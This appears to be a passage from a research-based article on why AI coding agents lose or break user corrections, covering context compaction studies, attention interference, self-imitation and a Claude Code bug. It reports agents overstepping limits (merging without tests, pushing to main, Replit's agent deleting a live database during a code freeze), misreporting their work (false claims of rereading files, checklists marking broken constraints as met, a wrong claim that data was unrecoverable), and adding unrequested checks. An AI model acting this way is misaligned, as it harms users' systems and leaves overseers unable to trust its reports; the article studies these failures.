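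In one task, ProgramBench, an agent gets a working program that it can run but not read, and must write its own version. The opening message gives three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and make the work original. After a compaction, the agent can still find its code on disk, but the summary is its only source for these rules. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 read each summary and record which rules it still contained. A human check of 110 summaries agreed well with the model's records and suggested that, if anything, the model had counted too many rules as kept.

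The summaries omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules at the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth, 2.41 by the fifteenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. They did so even though OpenCode's prompt includes an instruction to keep "constraints, or preferences that should persist". Averaged across all its summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules and GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 and never omitted all three at once.

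Salle and colleagues describe the loss as compounding, since a rule missing from one summary can't return in later ones. But it compounds more slowly than the first summary would suggest. That summary lost an average of 0.92 of three rules, so each rule had about a 69% chance of surviving. If every later summary dropped each remaining rule independently at the same rate, a rule would have about a 2.6% chance of surviving ten compactions, and the tenth summary would contain fewer than 0.1 of the three rules on average. It actually contained about 1.07.

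At the other extreme, if only the first summary had dropped rules, the average loss would have stayed at 0.92. The actual figure was 1.93, between these two cases. The average number of rules left fell from 2.08 after the first compaction to 1.07 after the tenth, so each later summary dropped about 7% of the remaining rules on average, compared with 31% at the first. A rule that makes it into the first summary therefore seems much safer afterwards. One likely reason is that the model writing the next summary works from the previous one, where the rule may already be in a list of instructions.

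Differences between models also explain part of the pattern. If one model loses nearly everything at once and another keeps nearly everything, average retention after ten compactions will be far higher than independent losses would give. The mix of models also changes with the number of compactions. With compaction set to start at 160,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. The results for the tenth compaction therefore come mostly from the two OpenAI models, which drop more rules. Some of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 reflects that change, so the loss within a single run is probably slower than 7% per compaction.

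If this holds in ordinary sessions, most of the loss happens at the first compaction after a correction, and a developer who repeats the pnpm rule soon after that compaction would recover most of what was lost. To check whether the rule survived, they can look for it in the summary, which Claude Code keeps in the session's transcript, or ask the agent which rules it is following.

Compaction can lose a rule without visibly lowering the quality of the agent's work. Starting compaction anywhere between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens made little difference to the benchmark scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on a task that involved reproducing research papers. The agents could generally recover what they needed by rereading their own files, so a user judging an agent by its progress would have no reason to suspect that it had lost the rules.

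### What summaries drop in real sessions

Salle and colleagues also studied 44 sessions in which a person was steering the agent. The sessions came from *SWE-chat*, the collection of real coding sessions mentioned above, and all were recorded with Claude Code and had at least one compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 read the conversation before the compaction, listed the instructions still in force (269 in total), and judged whether the summary preserved each one.

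The summaries dropped 19% of the instructions, or 24.5% according to a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. They dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, which describe how to work, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which put something off limits.

This is probably because a description of a feature helps the agent continue the task, while a rule about method often doesn't. The agent can also rediscover a feature by reading the code it has already written, but it can't find rules like "pause for review between phases" or "don't touch the payment page" there.

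This matters for corrections because many of them concern how the agent should work or what it should leave alone. But the sample was small. The summaries lost 14 of 39 process instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 52%. The researchers counted instructions to use a particular tool, like the pnpm rule, as a separate type. The summaries had dropped three of the 14 tool instructions that became relevant again after compaction, which is too few to give a reliable rate.

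### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Wang and colleagues found that 17% of rules survived compaction, and Salle and colleagues found that 81% did. The two studies measured different things, so both figures can be correct.

Differences between the models explain much of the gap. The 17% comes largely from small open-weight models and from two methods that write no summary. The Claude Code sessions used Anthropic's models, and the ProgramBench results show that even large models can differ widely.

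The rules also differed, because ConPact's are unrelated to the conversation around them. For example, a user asks for help with code and adds that every number in the replies should be written as a word. That rule isn't needed to continue the work, so a model may drop it when compacting the conversation. More than a third of the 269 real instructions, by contrast, were feature requirements, which are part of the work. ConPact also put each rule in the first message by default, where it was least likely to survive, while a real user may have given an instruction shortly before the compaction.

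Most of ConPact's conversations were stitched together from separate ones. On average, a 100,000-token chat in the tests combined 128 conversations with ChatGPT, so a model might reasonably assume that a rule from the first no longer applied by the last. Wang and colleagues grouped conversations on similar topics to reduce this problem, but most models still kept the smallest share of rules in the chats. Stitching can't fully explain the losses, because the open-weight models kept fewer than 20% of the rules even in the 100,000-token research tasks, which were continuous.

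The two studies also used different standards to decide whether an instruction had survived. Wang and colleagues told their judge to be strict and look for the rule as a stated instruction. Salle and colleagues accepted a summary that clearly implied the instruction, so a description of a finished feature could count as preserving the requirement behind it.

For a developer using Claude Code, 81% is the more accurate overall figure, but the figure for corrections is probably lower. A reasonable guess is that each compaction loses about one in three rules about how to work, as it does with process instructions and scope exclusions. A developer running a small model on their own computer will probably lose more.

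### Do dropped rules get broken?

Salle and colleagues checked whether agents later violated the instructions that their summaries had dropped. In the real sessions, 24 dropped instructions became relevant again, and the agents violated seven (29%). They violated 26 of the 137 preserved instructions that became relevant (19%). The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

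The ProgramBench results are similar. The researchers left out runs in which the agent had broken a rule before the first compaction, then checked each rule after each summary. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) after a summary had dropped it and in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) after a summary had kept it. This difference, too, could be chance. In the runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it had usually done so before any compaction, so a summary dropping the rule can't explain those cases.

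These results are weaker than those of the free-response test, in which compaction removed almost all of a rule's effect, most likely because losing a rule matters only when the agent would otherwise do something else. ConPact tested rules chosen to go against common behaviour, so the model usually did the wrong thing without them. Many real instructions ask for something the agent would have done anyway. Losing the pnpm rule is more dangerous, because the agent probably uses npm by default and nothing else in the chat would stop it from doing so.

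In 26 cases, nearly one in five, the agent broke an instruction that the summary still contained, so better summaries could prevent only some repeated mistakes.

### When the instructions stay and the reasons go

Shortening a context can also remove the agent's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Claude Code normally keeps it in the conversation so that the model has a record on later turns of why it made an edit or ran a command.

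On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Resuming such a session is expensive because the provider has by then deleted the stored computation that makes repeated calls cheap. Claude Code was supposed to remove the older reasoning once, when the user came back. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug made it remove older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent also lost its reasoning from the current turn.

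The user's messages and the record of the agent's tool calls stayed in place. Suppose the agent in the pnpm session had worked out that the newest version of the calendar package clashed with another part of the website, and had pinned an older version. If it never wrote the reason in a message or a file, it would later see the older version number without knowing why it was chosen. Updating the package would look like a harmless improvement, and the agent would bring back the clash.

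Users complained that the agent had become forgetful, repeated itself and chose tools strangely, and Anthropic attributes these complaints to the bug. The bug affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. Finding the cause took more than a week. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments at the company made it hard to reproduce.

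The case is good evidence that missing reasoning can make an agent repeat itself, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. Anthropic published no count of repeated mistakes before, during and after the bug. Between 4 March and 7 April, Claude Code also had a lower default for how much the model reasons before acting, which probably contributed more to some of the complaints than the bug did.

In one experiment, Salle and colleagues removed all reasoning older than the last ten turns before each compaction. GPT-5.4's average score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models the bug affected, showed no such drop. Losing old reasoning once per compaction is much less severe than losing it on every turn, and an agent that repeats itself may still finish the task and score well.

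Some of the logs that Tang and colleagues studied may also date from the two weeks when the bug was active, since the logs run to April 2026 and come partly from Claude Code. The log of such a session would show the agent going against a developer's earlier instruction, and a reader would probably conclude that the agent had ignored an instruction it still had.

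## Why does an agent break a correction that it can still read?

In the ConPact tests, gpt-oss-120b followed a rule much less often when it appeared at the start of a full conversation than when the researchers repeated it after a summary, just before the question. The model could read the rule both times, so the difference must come from the text around it.

### How a model weighs its context

A language model writes one token at a time. For each new token, it performs an operation called attention, which starts by scoring every earlier token in the context on how well that token matches the current position. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and blends information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. A model runs many copies of this operation, called heads, side by side, and repeats the process over many layers.

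Training usually teaches models to give corrections high scores. But because the weights add up to one, any other passage that scores well leaves less weight for the correction. Attention also can't switch a passage off, because, as *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out, every stored entry takes part in every attention computation. So in the pnpm session, the agent's original `npm install` competes with the developer's correction for weight each time the model writes an install command.

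### One line in a long record

Agents add far more text to a session than their users do. In the sessions *SWE-chat* had collected by September 2026, developers typed about 229,000 prompts and agents made about 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine per prompt.

Language models tend to become less accurate as their input grows. Chroma, which makes a search database for AI applications, called this "context rot" in a July 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber. According to *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on trimming the contexts of coding agents, they measured the decline across the models of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar 2025 result for code, in which nine models with advertised windows of 128,000 to a million tokens did much worse on questions about long code once the input passed 32,000 tokens.

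*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) applies this to a coding agent that moves a robot arm. The user states a safety constraint near the start. By the time the arm gets close to the object it must avoid, tool results and images may have pushed the constraint tens of thousands of tokens back. The paper concludes that the constraint may no longer guide the agent, but the evidence it cites comes mostly from studies of retrieval and chat.

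Two experiments suggest that context length isn't the main problem. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with a window of either 200,000 or a million tokens. With the larger window, the model scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gave agents tasks with 2 to 32 dependent steps. Success fell as the number of steps rose. Padding the context did not make the decline steeper, but shortening it did. The paper attributes the decline to the number of steps.

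Both experiments measured whether the agent completed its task. An agent can complete a task while breaking a rule about how to do it, so a longer context could improve the score and still make the agent less likely to follow a correction.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested rule-following in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. A rule in CLAUDE.md told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, and a program checked each function. Without the rule, the agent never added the comment. With it, compliance was mostly between 60% and 68%. It did not detectably change with the file's length (25 or 500 lines), the rule's position in the file, or the presence of a second file that contradicted it. Even a 500-line file is short next to the record of a long session, so these results are weak evidence about how tool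 output affects compliance.

Compliance did fall within sessions. On average, the odds that the agent included the comment fell by 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that began at 75% compliance would fall to about 63% after ten more functions. The actual decline varied by task. It was steep when the agent built an analytics page, slight when it reworked a sidebar, and absent on average when it added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern only after collecting the data and treats it as a finding that others need to replicate.

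Distance from the rule doesn't explain the whole decline. On the analytics page, the share of functions in component files (reusable pieces of a page) that had the comment fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among functions 16 to 23. Compliance stayed high in page and layout files, although the agent wrote some of them just as late. The agent may have copied the omission from components it had already written, but McMillan did not test this.

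Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked real commits by coding agents against the instruction files in the same projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but there was a sharp split between instructions they followed consistently and ones they essentially never followed. If a long record were the main cause, the same instruction should sometimes fail and sometimes succeed. An instruction that always fails more likely has a problem of its own, such as a conflict with the model's default behavior.

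There is evidence that coding agents follow rules less reliably as a session goes on. But the evidence that the volume of tool output causes this decline still comes mostly from tests of retrieval and code comprehension.

### Old versions that stay in the context

A correction usually replaces something, and the agent can still read the old version. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories get in the way of newer ones. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted psychologists' tests of this for language models. A model read a stream of updates to 46 named items, much like a nurse's log in which a patient's blood pressure reads 120, then 128, then 125. It then had to give each item's latest value. The number of updates per item ranged from 3 to 400.

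Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled, and the wrong answers were mostly older values of the right item. The decline also appeared when Wang and Sun held input length constant, so length alone could not explain it. Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, but a larger context window made no significant difference. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped very little.

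*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. In all 39 models it tested, old information disrupted recall of new information more than the reverse. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from this year on logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between 16 warehouse slots. The models had to say what a given slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's replies reached the length limit before giving an answer. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly.

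These logs are much harder to follow than a correction, because each operation depends on earlier ones and the model has to work through them all. Newer models do well when a new value simply replaces an old one. Even with 256 old values in the context, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini gave the current value on all 36 prompts, while the older GPT-4o gave an old value on 32.

Guo and colleagues also give a simplified mathematical account of why old values can win. Suppose a model copies one of several recorded values, with a probability equal to the attention weight on it. Let s_c be the score of the current value and s_1 to s_k the scores of the k old ones. Then:

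P(current) ÷ P(any old value) = e^(s_c/T) ÷ (e^(s_1/T) + … + e^(s_k/T))

T is a constant that sets how much a difference in scores matters. If the current value has three times the weight of any single old value, the model picks it 75% of the time when there is one old value but only 25% of the time when there are nine, even though the current value's score is the same in both cases.

Experiments on small open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, fit this account. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, a simple classifier reading the model's internal state still assigned the current value an average probability of about 85%, so the model had the information but did not use it. The share of attention on old values was also about 19 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

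Another experiment, on the very small model Pythia-160M, is relevant to corrections that work for a while. The researchers repaired the stored record of an update so that attention would match it properly. The repair fixed 92.8% of errors when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% of the same errors when the rest of the conversation, including a later mention of the old value, came in between. So an agent that obeys a correction on the next step may still break it forty turns later.

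Repeating the old value near the question also caused errors, even with an explicit statement that the value was out of date. Moving the repeated value closer to the question raised the rate at which Qwen answered with it from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o made no such errors in either position. A user who writes "you used npm again" puts the banned word back near the end of the context, which might be a problem with a small model but, judging by GPT-4o, less of one with a larger model.

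Interference is a weak explanation for the pnpm case. The session contains one `npm install` and several pnpm commands, and strong models handle far more outdated values than that. Interference fits better when a user has revised the same thing many times, such as a button that went from blue to green to grey. The tests also ask the model directly for the current value. A coding agent has to use the right package manager without being asked which one applies, and it may fail to do so even if it knows the answer. None of these experiments tested the model as a coding agent, and Guo and colleagues caution that their results don't estimate how often deployed agents fail.

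### The model's own earlier replies

Models learn from examples in their context. If a user shows a model three questions with answers in a certain format, the model will usually answer a fourth in the same format. Its own earlier replies can act as examples too, including the ones the user objected to.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do better without seeing their own earlier replies. They had four models (three open ones and GPT-5.2) write new answers to the user's later messages in 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. The models saw either the whole conversation, only the user's messages, only the last exchange, the user's messages with a one-sentence summary of each reply, or nothing before the current message. GPT-5 judged which answer was better. In a sample of 80 judgments, it agreed with a human on quality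 92.5% of the time.

Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary left answers about as good as with the full history for three of the four models, by the researchers' fairly generous standard. Removing the replies altogether lowered quality for all but one model. In most of these comparisons, however, the earlier replies came from whichever model the user originally talked to. When each model saw its own replies instead, removing them often made no difference.

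The researchers looked for cases in which an earlier reply had made a later one worse. They used a model to classify 729 of GPT-5.2's answers, and it labeled 14.3% as affected. The most common problem was that an answer kept the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had corrected it or asked for something different. In one conversation, a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on a piece of code, and the model wrote another version of the code instead.

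In another conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a flat map, and three turns later wrote "use t-SNE instead" (t-SNE is another such method). With its earlier answer in the context, the model switched to t-SNE but kept a distance setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. Without the earlier answer, it wrote correct code. Agent users complain about similar failures, where the agent makes the change but keeps part of the old approach.

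Huang and colleagues tested whether the length of the conversation caused the errors by replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and rerunning the affected turns. The errors disappeared in every case. This was partly guaranteed, because an error cannot carry over from a reply that has been removed. Still, the result suggests that extra length alone does not cause these errors.

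*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, given either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. Performance was on average 39% lower when the tasks came in pieces. Models often answered too early, based on guesses, and then did not recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the drop reflects a gap between what users mean and what models infer, not a lack of ability. That may well be true of vague requests, but a correction such as "use pnpm, not npm" leaves little to infer.

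*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The newer models' scores still fell when the instructions came in pieces, but by less than the older GPT-4o's. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 and GPT-4o lost 0.193.

They then replayed the conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%), a net gain of 108 successes out of 1,924. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since in reruns of 60 of the strongest edits, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. Filler as long as the original replies worked as well as the single word, so the content of the replies mattered, not just their length.

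Replacing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on choosing the right software functions to call but lowered them by 0.133 on writing code. A request to change a program often makes sense only if the model can see the program, so this approach is hard to use with coding agents.

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines the attention weights of small models acting as agents in mazes, web shops and similar settings. As the context grew, the models paid more attention to their own earlier replies, while attention to the user's side of the conversation stayed about the same. Each token also tended to attend to tokens at the same position in earlier replies, as if the model were copying them. Periodically clearing old rounds of the conversation raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.4 to 68.9.

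If coding agents imitate themselves in the same way, how well a correction holds should depend on when it comes. The pnpm correction came early, so most of the install commands in the context are correct and should make the agent more likely to keep using pnpm. If a developer asks for shorter comments after the agent has written two thousand lines of long ones, the correction should be less likely to hold, because nearly every example in the context goes against it. This is an inference from studies of chat and of agents in simple environments, none of which measured self-imitation after a correction in a coding session.

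### Cursor's explanation for rules that stop working

A user of the code editor Cursor complained on its forum, in a thread titled *CRITICAL*, that the agent broke his rules whenever Cursor compressed a long conversation. The rules stayed in the context but seemed to stop working. He had upgraded to version 3.0.13, in a build from April 2026, and was using Claude Opus 4.6.

A Cursor employee said that the rules stay in a part of the input that Cursor never summarises, but that the model can follow them less well once compression has replaced the chat with a summary. The employee attributed this to the model, called it a known issue, and suggested keeping sessions shorter and repeating the key rules after a compression.

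This is a vendor's account, and Cursor gave no data to support it. The user disputed it because he had used the same model without trouble all week before the upgrade. The employee then acknowledged that version 3.0 had changed how Cursor passes rules to the model. When the user asked the agent to check its context, it quoted a heading telling it to follow the user's rules "if appropriate", which makes them sound optional. The employee agreed that such wording can affect how strictly a model follows rules, but wouldn't share the details of the prompt. The user's trouble may have come from the new wording, from compression, or from both.

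If the employee is right, length can't be the reason, because compression makes the context much shorter and a rule at the start should then compete with less text. Self-imitation is a better candidate. A long chat in which the agent has followed the rules contains many examples for it to imitate, and a summary removes nearly all of them. Nobody appears to have tested this.

There is some evidence that long coding sessions change how a model behaves. *ContextEcho* (2026) took snapshots of the context at different points in 57 real Claude Code and Codex sessions and questioned models with each snapshot as their context. Models, including the most capable ones, drifted from their usual manner as an assistant, and one message reminding them of that manner restored it in nearly all the cases measured. The experiment did not test whether models obeyed rules, so it offers only indirect support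 for Cursor's advice to repeat the rules.

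## Why does an agent admit a mistake and then make it again?

Sometimes, when the user objects, an agent apologises, states the rule correctly, and then breaks it again within a few turns. Stating the rule correctly shows that the agent can still read the correction.

### Two reported cases

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, describes a session in which Claude fixed a bug by removing one word from two lines of code. When told to ship the fix, Claude used administrator rights to merge it without waiting for the automated tests. Meiklejohn objected, and Claude apologised. It had done the same thing before but had no memory of it because it had never saved a note. Claude then pushed another change straight to the project's main branch, skipping the usual separate branch and review. After a second objection, it apologised again and saved a note not to do that.

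The two errors in that session broke different rules, though each skipped a safeguard. The merge without tests was an exact repeat of an error from an earlier incident. Meiklejohn adds that the agent should already have had the note it saved at the end, which suggests that the second error was not new either.

The best-known case is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he complained of unauthorised changes and invented data, and the agent wrote an apology email at his request. On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live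 Database*, Lemkin wrote that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion.

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025, in *Fortune*) reported the deletion and the agent's apology. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Lemkin's screenshots show the agent writing that it had "panicked" and had disregarded an instruction to show him every proposed change first. The agent wrote this after the worst breach, so it is not an example of an admission that failed to prevent a breach. The earlier apology email is a better example, although it isn't clear that it covered the code freezes.

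Neither case shows how often agents repeat a mistake after admitting it. Users write about the times it happens, and few would publish a post about an agent that apologised and didn't make the mistake again.

### What an apology changes

An agent's apology is probably weak evidence that it will act differently, though this is an inference from how agents work. The model writes the apology as a reply to the user's objection. Unless the agent also changes a file or a setting, the apology can affect its next action only as text in its context.

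The agent's admission can still help because it repeats the rule, and the restated rule may remain when the harness shortens the context. But it has to compete with everything else in the context, just as the user's correction does.

An agent can make a more lasting change by saving a note, as Claude did after its second apology to Meiklejohn. The note can bring the rule into later sessions, but Meiklejohn expected the agent to ignore it.

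An admission can also be factually wrong. Replit's agent claimed that the data could not be recovered, but The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* cites Replit's documentation, which describes a rollback that also reverses database changes. Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* on the Universidad de Alicante's blog.

The reasons an agent gives for its mistakes should be treated with the same caution. Tech Trenches' *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract* cites a bug report in which Claude said that its default mode wins because it takes "less cognitive effort". A model asked to explain an earlier action can read the transcript, and perhaps the reasoning it wrote at the time, but it has no record of the computation that produced the action. People often explain their own mistakes with reasons like "panicked" and "less effort",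 so a model trained on human writing could give the same reasons whatever the real cause.

Users can check some claims in an agent's apology against the log of its tool calls. In the forum post *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a user describes Claude reporting that it had reread a file when the log showed it had loaded only 30 lines, about a fifth of the file. On a later occasion it loaded only 15. A promise to follow a rule in future can't be checked this way until the next time the rule applies.

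### Stating a rule while breaking it

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) measured the gap between stating rules and following them. The task was to develop scientific research ideas, not to write code. Each of 38 briefs gave an objective, five to eight hard constraints (such as a limit on resources) and three to five banned moves. Seven models each wrote a proposal and revised it, for six turns in all. In the pressure condition, the user's messages kept asking for more, for example "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component," while the system prompt told the model to keep track of the constraints.

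After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the objective, the constraints and the banned moves word for word. The original conversation continued without the question or the answer, so neither could serve as a reminder. The last restatement in each conversation was 97.3% accurate on average, and most of the errors came from Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that hit a length limit. The brief was still in the context, which never filled more than 6.3% of a model's window. The question therefore tested whether the model could find and reproduce the rules while its proposal was departing from them, not whether it had long-term memory.

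Kruthof's main measure, the knows-but-violates rate, is the share of pressure runs in which the final proposal did not fully respect the hard constraints even though the model's last restatement was at least 80% accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all the proposals, and GPT-5.4 judged them again as a check.

| Model | Knows but violates (Opus 4.6 as judge) | Knows but violates (GPT-5.4 as judge) | Average share of constraints not met (Opus 4.6 as judge) |
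|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The two judges produced different failure rates, but under both, pressure lowered adherence and GPT-5.4 failed least often. The high rates are less alarming because, under the Opus judge, about nine in ten failing proposals only stretched a constraint, and some would have failed without any pressure. Flash-Lite, for example, already had a failure rate of 42.1% after its first answer.

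Human ratings give better evidence that pressure leads to real violations. Kruthof and three volunteers rated 109 proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. They found an outright violation in 7.7% of the proposals that models wrote in a single turn and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

Models drifted early. Kruthof's auditor, a second AI reviewer, classed 314 of the pressure runs as drifting and flagged the first problem by turn two in 72% of them. Flash-Lite's drift rate rose from 42.1% after turn one to 78.9% after turn two, then more slowly to 86.8% by turn five. GPT-5.4's rate never exceeded 21.1%. A user who objects at turn ten may therefore be objecting to something that began with their second message.

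The prompts also required each model to finish with a checklist of the constraints. Among the five commercial models, the judge found 282 cases where a proposal departed from a constraint. The constraint appeared on the model's checklist in 229 of them, and the model marked it as met in 223 and never as broken. In some of these cases the model may have interpreted the constraint generously, but a user who relied on the checklist would not have learned which constraints the proposal had departed from. Tang and colleagues found similar reports in real coding sessions, where agents claimed to have met a developer's condition despite visible evidence that they had not.

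Kruthof also tested whether a reminder helped, in one condition by having the model go back over the brief after turns two and four. This is closer to an agent restating a rule in an apology, because the text stays in the context. The rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3 but changed little for Llama (93.4% to 92.1%) or Flash-Lite (76.3% to 72.4%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 25.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 98.7% to 86.8% with GPT-5.4 as judge, and by more when Kruthof left out answers that had hit a length limit.

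Another experiment was even closer to a user's correction. After each of the first five turns, a smaller model named the constraints the proposal failed to meet. This lowered the rate for Flash-Lite by about 26 points but made no detectable difference for Sonnet, Llama or Qwen3. Kruthof ran the experiment only once per brief, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

None of this shows that coding agents behave the same way. Kruthof tested three models on ten coding briefs and does not claim that the finding carries over to coding. Flash-Lite failed 16 of 20 coding runs under pressure, but it also failed 19 of 20 without it, so pressure cannot explain its failures. A research proposal also has no tests to fail, whereas breaking some rules in code produces an error that the agent will see.

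### When a correction does change the answer

Objections often work, at least for one reply. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models play a company's purchasing assistant and recommend a supplier for printer toner. A regulation in the system prompt favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate, but they charged nearly twice as much as the others. When a model chose an uncertified supplier, a second message challenged the choice in one of three ways.

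The neutral message asked the assistant to double-check, without mentioning the rule. The researchers write that the assistant "frequently" corrected non-compliant answers after this message, but in 18 of the 22 combinations of model and fine that they report, fewer than half of those answers became compliant. The share ranged from 0% to 92%. Asking whether the regulation required certified suppliers had similarly mixed results. A direct correction, which stated that the regulation required a certified supplier and asked the assistant to think again, made 67% to 100% of answers compliant.

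These figures come from small groups of answers. The system prompt in these trials mentioned the regulation but did not say that anyone had to follow it. The direct correction added that fact, so some of the improvement came from new information rather than a reminder.

The experiment also stopped after the second reply, so the assistant only had to reconsider the purchase it had just discussed, with the correction as the latest message. To reproduce what users complain about, the researchers would have had to move on to other requests and later bring up a new purchase that raised the same choice. Kruthof's models faced something closer to this, because every turn brought a new demand and a new chance to break the old constraints.

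The two results are compatible because a model can accept a correction when the latest message is about the rule, then stop following it when later messages are about something else. Real sessions also suggest that objections have some effect. Tang and colleagues found 1,504 episodes with a resolution visible in the log, and in 91.49% of these the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. But they recorded only episodes that drew an objection, and a visible fix does not show that the mistake did not recur.

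### Why the next action differs from the apology

One explanation is that models give too much weight to the latest message. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, after the assistant had chosen a certified supplier, some follow-up messages said that the user's manager wanted the cheapest option. In 31 of the 44 reported combinations of model and fine, fewer than half of the answers stayed compliant. So most of the models that accepted a correction could also be talked out of a correct answer. In a coding session, the message after a correction is usually the next task, which neither contradicts nor mentions the rule.

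Kruthof doubts that deference to the latest message fully explains the failures, because models that received identical messages failed at very different rates. This shows that models don't all defer equally, but deference could still be the full explanation if some models defer much more than others.

The model may instead retain both instructions but give the rule less weight. Okamoto and colleagues found that 96% of 6,743 rule-breaking answers mentioned the regulation, often with an argument that cost or speed justified ignoring it. Urgency reduced compliance especially strongly. When the user wrote that delivery had to be fast and the fine was small, no model followed the regulation more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked helped, but eight of the twelve models still complied significantly less under urgency.

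Meiklejohn's agent may have faced a similar conflict, because it had an instruction to ship the fix and waiting for the tests would have delayed that. Apologizing doesn't conflict with any other task, but at the next action, following the rule again means taking longer or leaving something undone.

The experiments can't fully separate these two explanations because the competing demand was usually also the most recent. But position seems to matter on its own, since models in Wang and colleagues' tests followed a rule far more often when the researchers repeated it just before the models had to act.

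Training may also contribute, because developers train models partly on people's judgments of their replies, and people may prefer an assistant that accepts criticism politely. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful to the user can work against training it to follow rules. But they did not vary the training, and developers' descriptions of their training methods did not predict which models complied.

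The models also didn't agree every time a user showed doubt. When the assistant had already chosen a certified supplier and the user asked it to double-check, most models kept that choice at least 80% of the time. A habit of agreeing may explain why an agent apologizes so readily, but it doesn't explain why the agent then runs the wrong command when nobody has asked it to.

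## When do habits from training override a correction?

An agent may repeat a corrected mistake because of a habit from training. Developers train models on a huge amount of public text and code. npm comes with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, so tutorials and build scripts probably use `npm install` far more than `pnpm install`. A model trained on them will tend to write npm unless something in its context points to pnpm.

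When a trained default like this clashes with what the user says, researchers call it a knowledge conflict, meaning that the model's parameters and its context favour different answers. Tang and colleagues attributed only 2.44% of their episodes to defaults, but a chat log rarely shows whether a habit caused a broken rule. Their examples include agents that refused to call an available AI model because their knowledge was out of date, and agents that added checks for unusual input to a script the developer had asked them to keep minimal.

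### One correction, many decisions

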